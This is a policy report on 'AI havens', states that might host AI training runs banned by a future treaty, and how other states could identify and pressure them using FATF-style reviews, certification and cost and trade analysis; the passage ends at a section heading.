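# Pressuring states that become havens for evading an AI treaty

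## What an AI haven is and how a state can be pressed

An AI haven is a state or territory where developers can do AI work that an international agreement prohibits, either because local law allows the work or because the authorities do not enforce the law against it. The name comes from "tax haven". In both cases, a group of states agrees on a restriction that applies only within their borders, and those who want to escape it look for a place outside. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of AI systems, so AI havens are a future problem. Anyone drafting such an agreement still has to plan for them, because governments will hesitate to restrict their own developers if the same work goes on elsewhere.

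To train an AI model, specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, repeat simple arithmetic on vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Compute is the processing capacity this takes. Because compute is expensive and countable, proposed limits often use FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would require each member state to prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP by any entity within its jurisdiction.

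Developers have a reason to move because each state's jurisdiction is limited. A training run that would be an offence in one country is lawful in a country that has not joined the treaty, and the code and chips work equally well in both. The reward for moving may also grow as more states join, because fewer competitors would still be carrying out such runs.

A move need not be very large to break a limit of 10^24 operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. A thousand of them at full speed would reach that limit in about 12 days. Real training runs seldom reach half the rated speed, so a month is a fairer guess. At the draft's 2025 price of around $500,000 for sixteen chips, the thousand would cost about $31 million before buildings and electricity. The largest training runs of recent years used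 more than a hundred times as much compute, and hosting work on that scale would require a far bigger site.

### Four kinds of host

The host state is the state where the data centre or developer is located. Host states differ in whether they have joined the agreement and in why the prohibited work continues there, and both differences affect what other states can usefully do.

Some hosts would be members that do not enforce the treaty. Such a state has accepted the limit and perhaps passed a law, but its officials ignore violations because a data centre brings investment or a ministry wants the model. Other members can at least point out that the state promised to comply.

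A member may also lack the means to enforce the treaty. It may have no inspectors who can tell what a building full of chips is computing, and no legal power to demand the records. Penalties alone do little because they make the state poorer without making it more capable. It needs money, training and technical help. Incapacity can be hard to tell from unwillingness. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, describes Afghanistan after the Taliban's return in 2021. The US State Department found that the country's financial intelligence unit, an office essential to cooperation against money laundering, was not operating. At the same time, people on international terrorism lists controlled the central bank.

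Many states outside the agreement would be indifferent. A country with no AI industry may have neither banned large training runs nor tried to attract them because it never considered the matter, and it would give up little by passing a law to restrict them. A non-member that deliberately uses lax rules to attract AI developers is harder to persuade. It advertises those rules and gains fees, investment, electricity sales or privileged access to the models. Its government has already weighed these benefits and will change the law only if it would lose more than it gains by keeping the rules lax.

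States can change from one kind to another. An indifferent country that receives its first big data centre gains jobs, tax revenue and a local company with an interest in keeping the rules as they are. This is a practical reason to approach likely hosts early, before they have these benefits to defend.

### How developers would use a haven

The simplest way to use a haven is to relocate there. A developer founds a company in the host state, moves its key staff and builds or leases a data centre. Relocating is slow and fairly visible, and it leaves the developer dependent on the host's goodwill.

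A developer can do a single training run in a host state without moving there. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and a foreign customer can send code and data over the internet, train the model on chips in the host state and download the finished weights. The customer's staff, offices and bank accounts can all stay in a member state. Whether the customer breaks the agreement depends on how it is drafted. A rule about data centres on a state's own territory would not cover the training run, but a rule about what companies in the state's jurisdiction may do, wherever their chips are, would. The member state would still have to find out about the run, and the evidence would be on machines abroad.

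A developer can also conceal its role by using a shell company, which has little business of its own and owners who are hard to trace. The shell company can buy hardware that suppliers would refuse to sell to the developer, or rent chips without the cloud company learning who the real customer is. These routes are easy to combine. For example, a developer in a member state could direct a shell company in a second country to rent chips in a third.

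Members could respond by targeting the developer. They can fine its local branch, freeze its assets, prosecute staff who live in or travel to their territory, and keep its products off their markets. These measures may well be enough against a company that still needs investors and customers in member states.

Pressure on the company works much less well when the host government protects it. A state may not send police or inspectors into another state's territory without consent, so members cannot search the data centre, seize the chips or stop a run in progress. They can ask for legal assistance or extradition, but states commonly refuse extradition when the conduct is not a crime under their own law, and in a haven it may not be. If members ruin one company, its staff can set up another at the same site. Punishing the company after it has trained a model also does not remove copies of the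 model, which survive the company. Only the host government can enter the building and cut the power, so pressure has to reach the government as well as the company.

### What exists in December 2026

States have agreed on few AI rules that a developer would need to evade. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, cites a count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them non-binding. The main exception is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international AI treaty written to be legally binding. The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-member organisation for human rights and democracy, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024.

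The convention concerns the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with the rights it protects, so it does not cover most training of new models. The closest it comes to a prohibition is requiring each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, which each party decides for itself.

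Each party may also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, whereas Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

The convention provides for mild monitoring. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. If parties disagree about what the convention requires, they negotiate or choose another peaceful means of settling the dispute. The convention sets no penalties for a party that falls short. It encourages parties to help outside states act consistently with its terms and join it.

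The convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of more than three months. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Even if four more had ratified the day after that October listing, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

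Hoxtell reports that in the negotiations, many EU governments and the European Commission preferred a text that many countries would join to an ambitious one with few members, and the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pressed for flexibility. China did not take part. Negotiators of a treaty banning large training runs would face the same choice, and it would be harder because any state that stayed out could host the banned runs.

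The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have begun to talk about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they held their first dialogue in September, the same week that President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The official Chinese list of results from that month's summit, published by China Military as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

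When the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this agreement would work. Trump warned on the same occasion that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

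None of these published results limits training. Some governments are already wary of what limits might lead to. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads the remark mainly as a criticism of American chip export controls. A campaign against AI havens would meet the same complaint.

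### How a pressure campaign proceeds

There is no AI case to study, so the closest working model comes from the fight against money laundering. The G7 group of large economies created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with 16 members, and in 1990 it published 40 recommendations on the laws and controls a country should have. The recommendations have no treaty force. When Zerden described FATF in 2022, it had 39 members and a secretariat of 65 people in Paris, but its regional bodies carried the standards to more than 200 economies. Experts from other states review each country's laws and practice in what FATF calls a mutual evaluation. FATF publishes two lists three times a year. The grey list covers countries with serious gaps that have promised reforms under monitoring, and it held 23 names in September 2022. The black list covers high-risk countries, and North Korea and Iran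 have a near-permanent place on it.

A campaign against AI havens could follow a similar course, except that members would first predict which states are likely to become hosts. FATF can skip this step because money laundering is continuous, so even a late review finds something to correct. A month-long training run, however, could begin and end between two editions of a list. The preparations take longer, because a large site needs a power connection, a building and a big order of chips, and a government that wants to attract such a site may have to change its law. Pressure has the best chance of preventing a run during those months of preparation.

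Assessors next review the state, comparing its law with the agreed standard and then checking whether the law works in practice. FATF added the second test later, using eleven "immediate outcomes" to measure effectiveness. An AI review would need both tests, since a state can ban large training runs and have nobody able to detect one. A careful review should also show whether a state that falls short needs help or is protecting a business. Under a related proposal, jurisdictional certification, an international body would certify states whose AI rules meet a standard.

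If the gaps are serious, the reviewing body negotiates with the government and puts the state on a public list if too little changes. The list gives everyone else the same signal at the same time, but it has to look fair to do so. Zerden reviews a book on FATF by the political scientist Julia Morse, who found that at least eighteen official US allies had been on the grey list over the years. This makes it harder to dismiss the list as a weapon against US opponents.

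The next step is penalties, where the precedent carries over least well. FATF has no power to restrict a country's payments. Banks abroad read the list and choose to add checks and costs, so banks in the listed country lose business and press their government to reform. Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement" and describes it working in Thailand and the Philippines. It relies on hundreds of thousands of compliance staff, most of them in private institutions, who look for suspicious money. Chip makers and cloud companies have no comparable workforce to judge how a country regulates AI training, so members would probably have to set the penalties themselves, by restricting the host's trade or banking or by withholding chips.

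The last step is removal from the list. A listed state gets an action plan, which is a set of reforms with deadlines, and leaves the list once it has completed them. Without a reliable way off the list, a government gains nothing by reforming. An AI action plan would face a problem that FATF's plans do not, because the host's customers may already have taken trained models abroad. The host can pass a law, hire inspectors and close a data centre, but it cannot bring back every copy. The plan would have to specify whether the state can leave the list anyway.

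## Predicting which states would host, and what they would earn

Members that want to approach likely hosts early must first work out which states those are. A government has a financial reason to host prohibited training if the gains exceed the expected losses. The gains are the extra income from developers who cannot do the work elsewhere, plus any access the government gets to the trained models. Only extra income counts, because a data centre that turns evaders away can still rent its chips to lawful customers. The expected losses are the harm from the penalties other states might impose, multiplied by the chance that those states find out and act.

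A state can host data centres without evading a treaty. Many governments now offer cheap land, tax breaks or fast permits to compete for investment, and almost all the work done in the resulting data centres would be lawful under any likely agreement.

### The World Bank's trade model

Michael Lokshin, a World Bank economist, developed the first formal trade model of computing. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), he compared 85 countries and examined whether developing countries with cheap energy could earn money by selling computation abroad. In the model, countries specialise in what they produce relatively cheaply, up to the limits of their capacity. The cost of a unit of computing depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre. Lokshin corrected electricity prices for subsidies, which make electricity in some countries look cheaper than it is.

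Selling to a foreign buyer has two drawbacks. Distance delays the reply, which matters when a finished model is answering users but hardly matters during training. The buyer may also distrust the seller's country, which Lokshin represents as a "sovereignty premium" added to the price.

Hardware makes up roughly 90 percent of the unit cost, and chips cost about the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent from one country to another. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but in the model, distrust among buyers in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all their exports. Expensive borrowing has a similar effect. If a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a big cloud company in the OECD, each chip-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the gap in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest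 producers.

Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, but it has 5 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil rank in the middle on cost but attract the most investment among developing economies. Lokshin concludes that developing countries lack institutional credibility more than cheap power. He uses credibility to mean enforceable data rules, stable regulation, dependable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the buyers' governments.

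The trust result depends heavily on the model's inputs. According to the *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), these include rule-of-law rankings, network delays and a grid reliability index that rests partly on scores Lokshin himself assigned, but no record of actual purchases. The model therefore estimates how distrust would affect trade, which is weaker evidence than seeing buyers turn down a cheap seller.

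*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, identifies a different main constraint, speed. It uses a financial model to compare a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. A year's delay costs a US site about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. However, the model assumes that a big technology company pays for the site from its own cash and that revenue is the same everywhere, so distrust and expensive loans cannot affect the ranking. The two studies agree that cheap power alone will not attract much investment.

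### Why an evader may choose differently

Lokshin's result is about ordinary customers, who can buy the same service at home. An evader compares the price in the haven with the value of a model it could not otherwise train. The result therefore doesn't show that the states with the weakest institutions would struggle to attract evaders.

For a small run the extra cost hardly matters. One-year contracts for an H100 chip cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that price, renting a thousand of them for a month, enough to break the 10^24 limit, would cost about $1.7 million. Lokshin's financing penalty of $0.29 an hour would add around 12 percent, or $200,000. Even if distrust doubled the price, many companies could still pay it.

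The narrow spread in costs also makes it harder to predict which states would host. If production costs hardly differ, almost any country that can obtain chips can offer training at a tolerable price. Lokshin describes computing as the easiest traded sector to enter on cost grounds. Hosts can also be far from users, since training does not require a quick connection to them.

An evader still has to trust its host not to seize the chips, copy the weights or close the site halfway through a run. This trust matters more as sites get larger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre near $40 billion, and few lenders would commit that much to a country whose main attraction is the lack of a law. Lokshin's finding is therefore fairly reassuring about new sites at the frontier of AI, but much less so about runs just above a legal limit. An evader could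 also rent chips instead of building a site, using a country that lawful customers already trust, provided that nobody there checks what the chips are doing. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) might then be a more practical base than Kyrgyzstan.

More states will become possible hosts as costs fall. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that by 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. A fixed limit on operations only partly slows this trend, because better training methods also get more out of the operations allowed.

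### What a 100 MW site would earn its host

A 100 MW site is large but well below the size that leading developers now use for training. If it drew full power all year, it would consume 876,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $50 to $80 per megawatt-hour, the host's power company would receive about $44 million to $70 million a year. The company would have to cover the cost of generating the electricity from this gross income, and it may have been able to sell the same electricity to other buyers.

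Renting out the chips brings in far more. The site could power about 70,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the servers and cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead modelled the newer GB200, assuming that customers pay $10 an hour and use the chips 70 percent of the time. They estimated that the site at full capacity would bring in nearly $200 million a month, which implies about 39,000 chips. The table applies the 70 percent rate to both types of chip and adds an illustrative 5 percent levy on the rent.

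| | H100 site | GB200 site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 70,000 | about 39,000 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $2.35 | $10 |
| Rent per year | about $1.0 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| Host's 5 percent levy | about $50 million | about $120 million |
| Gross electricity sales | $44–70 million | $44–70 million |

These sums could change quickly, since the H100 contract price had been only $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Short rentals cost more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by the chip rental marketplace Akash, cites a median on-demand price near $3.39 an hour. That price would raise the H100 site's annual rent to about $1.5 billion and the levy to about $73 million.

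Most of the rent goes to whoever owns the chips. If a foreign company owns them, the host receives the levy, the electricity payments and little else. A government that owns the site through a state company also keeps the profit, but it has to raise the capital. A 100 MW site would cost about $4 billion, scaled down from the gigawatt estimate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up 80 percent of such spending, and they assume that owners replace chips every four years. On those figures, the equipment would lose about $800 million in value each year. New chips also push down the rent on old ones, so income in the first year would be higher than the average.

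The levy may be optimistic for a lawful site, because governments are competing to tax data centres less. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. A haven could charge more because it offers something scarce. If evaders rented the whole GB200 site at twice the market price and the host took half of the extra, the host would earn about $1.2 billion a year from the premium alone. Few evaders could spend $4.8 billion a year on computing, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

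A host would earn much less from a single run. Renting a thousand H100s for a month costs $1.7 million, and a 5 percent levy on that would raise $85,000, which no government would risk a dispute over. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of training programmes for the leading models of 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The same levy on a $500 million programme would raise $25 million.

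Chip owners are also more tempted to host evaders when lawful demand is weak. SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips of every type sold out in early 2026. In such a market, an owner that refuses an evader soon finds another customer and loses only the premium the evader would have paid. If a treaty stopped large training runs in member states, some of the world's chips would lose their best customers, and owners with loans to repay would be more willing to accept prohibited work. The risk may therefore be highest just after the agreement takes effect.

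### The Gulf, Asia and small states

The Gulf states have money, energy and governments that can move fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before the war with Iran, a data centre in the UAE took about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* lists the five-gigawatt Stargate UAE project, Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the UAE and a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia for the developer xAI. Construction on all three was still under way in spring 2026. The Saudi government was still trying to attract developers that autumn, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

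The Gulf states' main motive is to depend less on oil. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a bargain in which the Gulf helps the United States expand AI quickly and receives advanced technology in return. The Gulf governments also hope to gain influence by supplying a resource that others need. Both aims depend on American companies, so openly hosting evaders would put at risk a much larger business than the hosting itself. The Gulf states would be more likely to host evaders if the United States stayed outside the treaty, because they would then have less reason to refuse.

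Central Asian governments want to earn money from their location and energy. Kazakhstan is building computing capacity with neighbouring markets in mind, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan AI Infrastructure* (2026). *Power, Pathways, and Policy* (Meirkhanova, 2026) describes governments in the region offering tax incentives, innovation zones and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. Meirkhanova warns that these plans will succeed only if policy accounts for the region's physical limits.

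The sites so far are tiny by commercial standards. Uzbekistan promotes its Karakalpakstan region as a tax-free zone for AI, and the Saudi firm DataVolt is building a 12 MW data centre there. The Times of Central Asia also reports two Uzbek clusters with Nvidia that should reach about 1 MW together. But 12 MW could power around 8,400 H100s, enough to finish the month-long run of a thousand chips in about four days, and 1 MW would be enough to finish it in six weeks. A country therefore does not need a world-class industry to become a host, though these particular projects may well have other chips and entirely lawful customers.

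Kyrgyzstan has a different reason to look for new business. It relies heavily on transit trade, and CAPS Unlock's *Kyrgyzstan's re-export model* describes how the 2024 collapse in the country's vehicle re-exports exposed the weakness of that model. Lokshin reports that Armenia, in the Caucasus, is already installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment.

In Southeast Asia, the main question is how governments will supervise a large industry that already exists. Malaysia is among the leading destinations for data centre investment in the developing world, and its state of Johor is the region's fastest-growing hub. An evader there would be one tenant among many, and so harder to spot than at a lone site in a desert. The expansion has also provoked opposition in Johor.

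Some small states already sell legal status. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register ships whose owners live elsewhere. Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, earns fees from websites that use its internet ending, .ai. These lawful businesses suggest how a small government might come to see its laws as a product. But training an AI requires a building, chips and power, while a ship can fly a flag without visiting the country and a website can use an .ai address from anywhere. A small state could host a modest site or register a company that rents chips in another country, but it would struggle to supply a gigawatt of power. Britain is also responsible for Anguilla's foreign relations, so other states could take their complaint to the British government.

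### Data embassies and special zones

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government sites. Estonia wanted to keep the state running if an enemy disabled or occupied its territory. Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa, who argues that a state can use data embassies to exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its borders.

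Other governments have turned the idea into a business. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would allow private data centres to serve a foreign entity under a foreign country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains that one of the draft's three types of hub, the Private Hub, would be run solely by a guest country. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* (August 2026) calls Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers". It also reports that India has explored an arrangement with the UAE, and that Singapore has considered a data embassy in GIFT City, a special financial zone in India.

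The Saudi law was still a draft in that account, and an undated guide by another law firm, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, also describes it as not enacted. Neither the draft nor Bahrain's law has evasion as its stated purpose, but both matter here because they separate the chips' location from the law that governs them.

A treaty member that hosts such a site for a non-member could ban large training runs everywhere else in the country and say that the guest's law applies on the site. If it had also promised to keep its officials out, as states do with diplomatic premises, it could not check what was happening there. If a non-member hosted a site for a member instead, the arrangement would help the treaty, because the member's ban would apply on the site. Treaty drafters could close the gap by making members responsible for all large training on their territory,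 whatever law they have agreed to apply there. Special economic zones need the same treatment if they have their own regulator, but not if they only reduce taxes.

### What holds a state back

No likely host makes the advanced chips it would need. Hosts would have to buy them from a few foreign suppliers, whose governments can attach conditions to exports, and replace them every few years to stay competitive. Internet Policy Review points out that even Saudi Arabia's planned data embassies would run on American chips and cloud software. Cutting off supplies would not stop developers from using chips already installed, but it would make a haven business hard to sustain.

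Finance is another constraint. A site for a thousand chips costs tens of millions of dollars, which a rich individual could pay. A 100 MW site needs around $4 billion from investors who mostly have business in member states. The World Bank found that in June 2025 high-income countries already had 77 percent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from the World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC, finds only sporadic projects in Central Asia but growing investment in Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and South Africa despite unreliable power.

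Governments that depend on others for their defence risk losing that protection as well as chips. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their scenario of a prolonged war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. A Gulf government would hesitate to offend the allies whose air defences protect such sites. But the same danger could make a data-centre owner more willing to host treaty evaders if its lawful customers have left, since it would need new ones.

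Hosting also creates few lasting jobs. Lokshin notes that selling computation takes capital and energy, whereas older kinds of outsourcing such as IT support take labour. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers poor countries' options more broadly and finds that several could bring in money but none would employ enough people. A government that closes a site would therefore anger few workers. The officials and companies that collect the income may still resist, and they are often better placed than workers to influence the law.

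### Indicators an assessor could watch

An assessor would look for several of the signs below together, because no single one identifies a future haven and most also appear in countries with an ordinary data centre industry.

- **Chip purchases without clear customers.** Orders or imports that exceed the host's known contracts deserve questions, especially if the buyer is a new company with hidden owners.
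- **Power connections and on-site turbines.** The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power after 13 months, and most large projects take two years or more. That gives time for talks. It does not help with a thousand H100s, which need only about 1.4 MW and could fit into an existing building.
- **Changes in the law.** The important clauses are those that exempt a zone from national AI rules, apply foreign law to a site, keep inspectors out or conceal customers' identities. A tax holiday alone is weak evidence.
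- **Rents far above the market.** A customer that pays double for the same chip on the same terms may be paying for the lax law. On-demand H100 prices in 2026 ran from about $2 to $12 an hour, so a comparison has to match the length of contract and the type of service.
- **Idle capacity and debt.** An owner that has lost its lawful customers has more to gain from an evader than one with a waiting list.
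- **State ownership and access to models.** A government that owns the chips earns more from each run. A contract that also gives it a copy of the trained model suggests a motive that money will not measure.
- **Sources of chips, loans and protection.** These show which states could influence the host. They are a better guide to how it would respond to pressure than to whether it would accept prohibited work.

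Rule-of-law rankings should be used with care. Lawful customers avoid countries with low scores, but an evader may accept the risk, and even a country with a high score can host the training if its own law doesn't forbid it. The assessor should therefore record separately whether a state could host a prohibited run, whether it would gain from one, and whether its law would stop it.

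## Setting the standard and reviewing states against it

An assessor who suspects that a country may become a haven needs a published standard to judge it by. Without one, the country's government can reply that the complaint is really about trade or political rivalry.

### Certifying states instead of companies

The most detailed proposal for such a standard is jurisdictional certification. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues suggest that governments create an International AI Organization to certify states, not companies or individual projects. The organization would write minimum safety standards with national regulators, then check whether each state has put them into law and can reliably enforce them. National regulators would still supervise the companies, partly so that international staff do not learn how leading developers train their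 models.

Members would enforce certification by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and they could also refuse to sell chips to such a state. This model comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states supervise air safety. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

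Trager and colleagues also consider making these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing a rule-breaker to others. With this condition, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. But such an agreement is harder to start, and if one large market left, others might follow.

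The proposal covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. A government that wanted to host a prohibited run could therefore place it under its defence ministry. A treaty against havens would have to cover such runs or accept the gap.

The proposal's example thresholds also leave a gap. They would require a licence for models trained with more than 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. A site with exactly 1,000 H100s would need no data centre licence, yet it could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about a month. Even 80 H100s could do it in a year at 40 percent of their rated speed. Trager and colleagues note that a threshold based on a site's total operations per second may work better than one based on its number of chips.

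*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares how closely international bodies monitor states. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. FATF and ICAO check whether states adopt the right rules and, in some cases, enforce them. Inspections of large data centres, similar to those of nuclear sites, would be more intrusive and harder for states to agree on. The paper also observes that many states outside FATF adopt its standards because they believe doing so is in their own interest. A haven may not see the AI standard that way, since it would lose customers by adopting it.

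Later writers have raised technical and political doubts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) objects that the plans of Ho and colleagues, like other international proposals, depend on tools that are not ready. For example, chips that securely count their own operations might take up to four years to develop and another four to come into wide use. The objection is weaker when applied to certifying states, because reviewers could start by checking laws, staffing and cloud companies' billing records.

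The political doubt is harder to answer. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity (reported in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Without the United States, certification would lose one of its largest markets and much of its influence over chip supplies.

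### How FATF reviews a country

FATF publishes its methodology, so a government knows in advance what the assessors will ask. The assessors rate each country separately on technical compliance with the 40 recommendations and on effectiveness, which they measure against 11 outcomes. For example, the recommendations require a country to make money laundering a crime, while one of the outcomes is that the authorities investigate and prosecute it and punish offenders.

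A review takes 14 months and a team of five or six experts from other countries, according to *Mutual Evaluation Report Process*, an undated online course. Much of the early work is remote. The country answers a questionnaire about its laws, and the assessors compare the answers with the recommendations. They also prepare a scoping note, which CFATF, the Caribbean regional body, defines as a list of the areas of higher and lower risk, so the team knows where to concentrate during its visit. The country then sends information on how well its system works, and the team travels there to meet officials and businesses.

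The assessors finish their draft straight after the visit. FATF's *More about mutual evaluations* explains that the country can comment on the draft and argue its case face to face, and that independent reviewers also read it. But only the assessors decide the text and ratings proposed to the plenary, the meeting of FATF's members. The plenary discusses both and works by consensus rather than majority vote. That makes it harder for a few hostile members to push through an unfair report, but a country's friends can also hold out for a better rating.

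FATF's procedures include a further check on quality and consistency after the plenary. The country then reports on its progress under regular follow-up, or under enhanced follow-up if FATF wants to watch it more closely. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures* describes a separate process for countries that need fundamental improvements. The International Co-operation Review Group handles these cases, and the countries can end up on a public list.

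Results count for more than legal texts. FATF (2020) emphasized effectiveness in any assessment and required a country to show that its system works against the risks it faces. FATF (2022) revised the method, and the current fifth round of reviews began in 2024. The legal questionnaire for this round is called an update, which suggests that assessors can spend less time on laws they have already examined and more on results. A first round of AI reviews would not have this advantage, since hardly any state has a relevant law that assessors could already have examined.

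Nine regional bodies apply the same standard to countries that are not FATF members. One of them, GIABA, belongs to the West African bloc ECOWAS and revised its procedures in January 2026 for a third round of reviews (GIABA, 2026). Experts from neighbouring countries assess a West African government, which can send its own experts to assess its neighbours. States outside FATF therefore help apply the rules, though they have much less say in writing them. The main danger is that neighbours go easy on each other, but joint reviews with FATF and the later consistency check reduce this risk.

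### A draft checklist for AI

An AI review could be much shorter than FATF's, because it would cover only one activity. For each of the six requirements in the checklist below, assessors would read the law and then look for evidence that it works, knowing that a government with something to hide might fake that evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence that it works | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|
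| Licence for large training runs | Applications, refusals and the staff time spent on each | Approve everything, or exempt a ministry or special zone |
| Register of large data centres | Entries that match chip imports, power connections and heat images | Omit state-owned sites, or split one site among several companies |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Bills for each customer, names of the real owners, reports of suspicious customers | Accept shell companies at face value |
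| Inspection powers | Reports of unannounced visits, inspectors' qualifications | Warn the site so that it can pause the run |
| Prosecutions | Court files, size of fines, proof of payment | Prosecute small firms and spare the valuable ones |
| Answers to foreign requests | Response times, and the requesting state's view of the answers | Reply quickly with incomplete records |

A licensing law can look complete but have gaps in the rules made under it. Korea's AI Framework Act, for example, exempts AI used solely for national defence or security "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". Schwab and colleagues point out that the decree therefore determines how far the law reaches. Assessors would need to see such decrees, as well as the rules of special zones and any data embassy agreements.

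Billing records are probably the best evidence about cloud customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify large customers, keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. Even at full rated speed, 10^24 operations take about 280,000 hours of H100 time, so an assessor could set aside customers who used less and question the rest.

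A developer could get round this by renting from four providers and staying below the figure at each. To catch this, providers would have to share information, and the assessor would have to add up the bills of customers with the same owner. The United States has little experience with this. A 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

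Electricity use is better for finding sites than for detecting training runs. The 1.4 MW that a thousand H100s draw would stand out in an ordinary office building but would be only 1.4 percent of the load at a 100 MW data centre. Ansari adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often they would raise false alarms. Software that also analyses network and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

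Assessors should give most weight to evidence from sources outside the government's control. Chip exporters' records may reveal hardware missing from the register, and foreign prosecutors know whether the government answered their requests usefully. Assessors could also try to rent chips through a shell company and see whether the provider asks who owns it. A lack of prosecutions is harder to interpret, since it could mean there were no violations or that the government didn't look for them.

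### National rules in 2026

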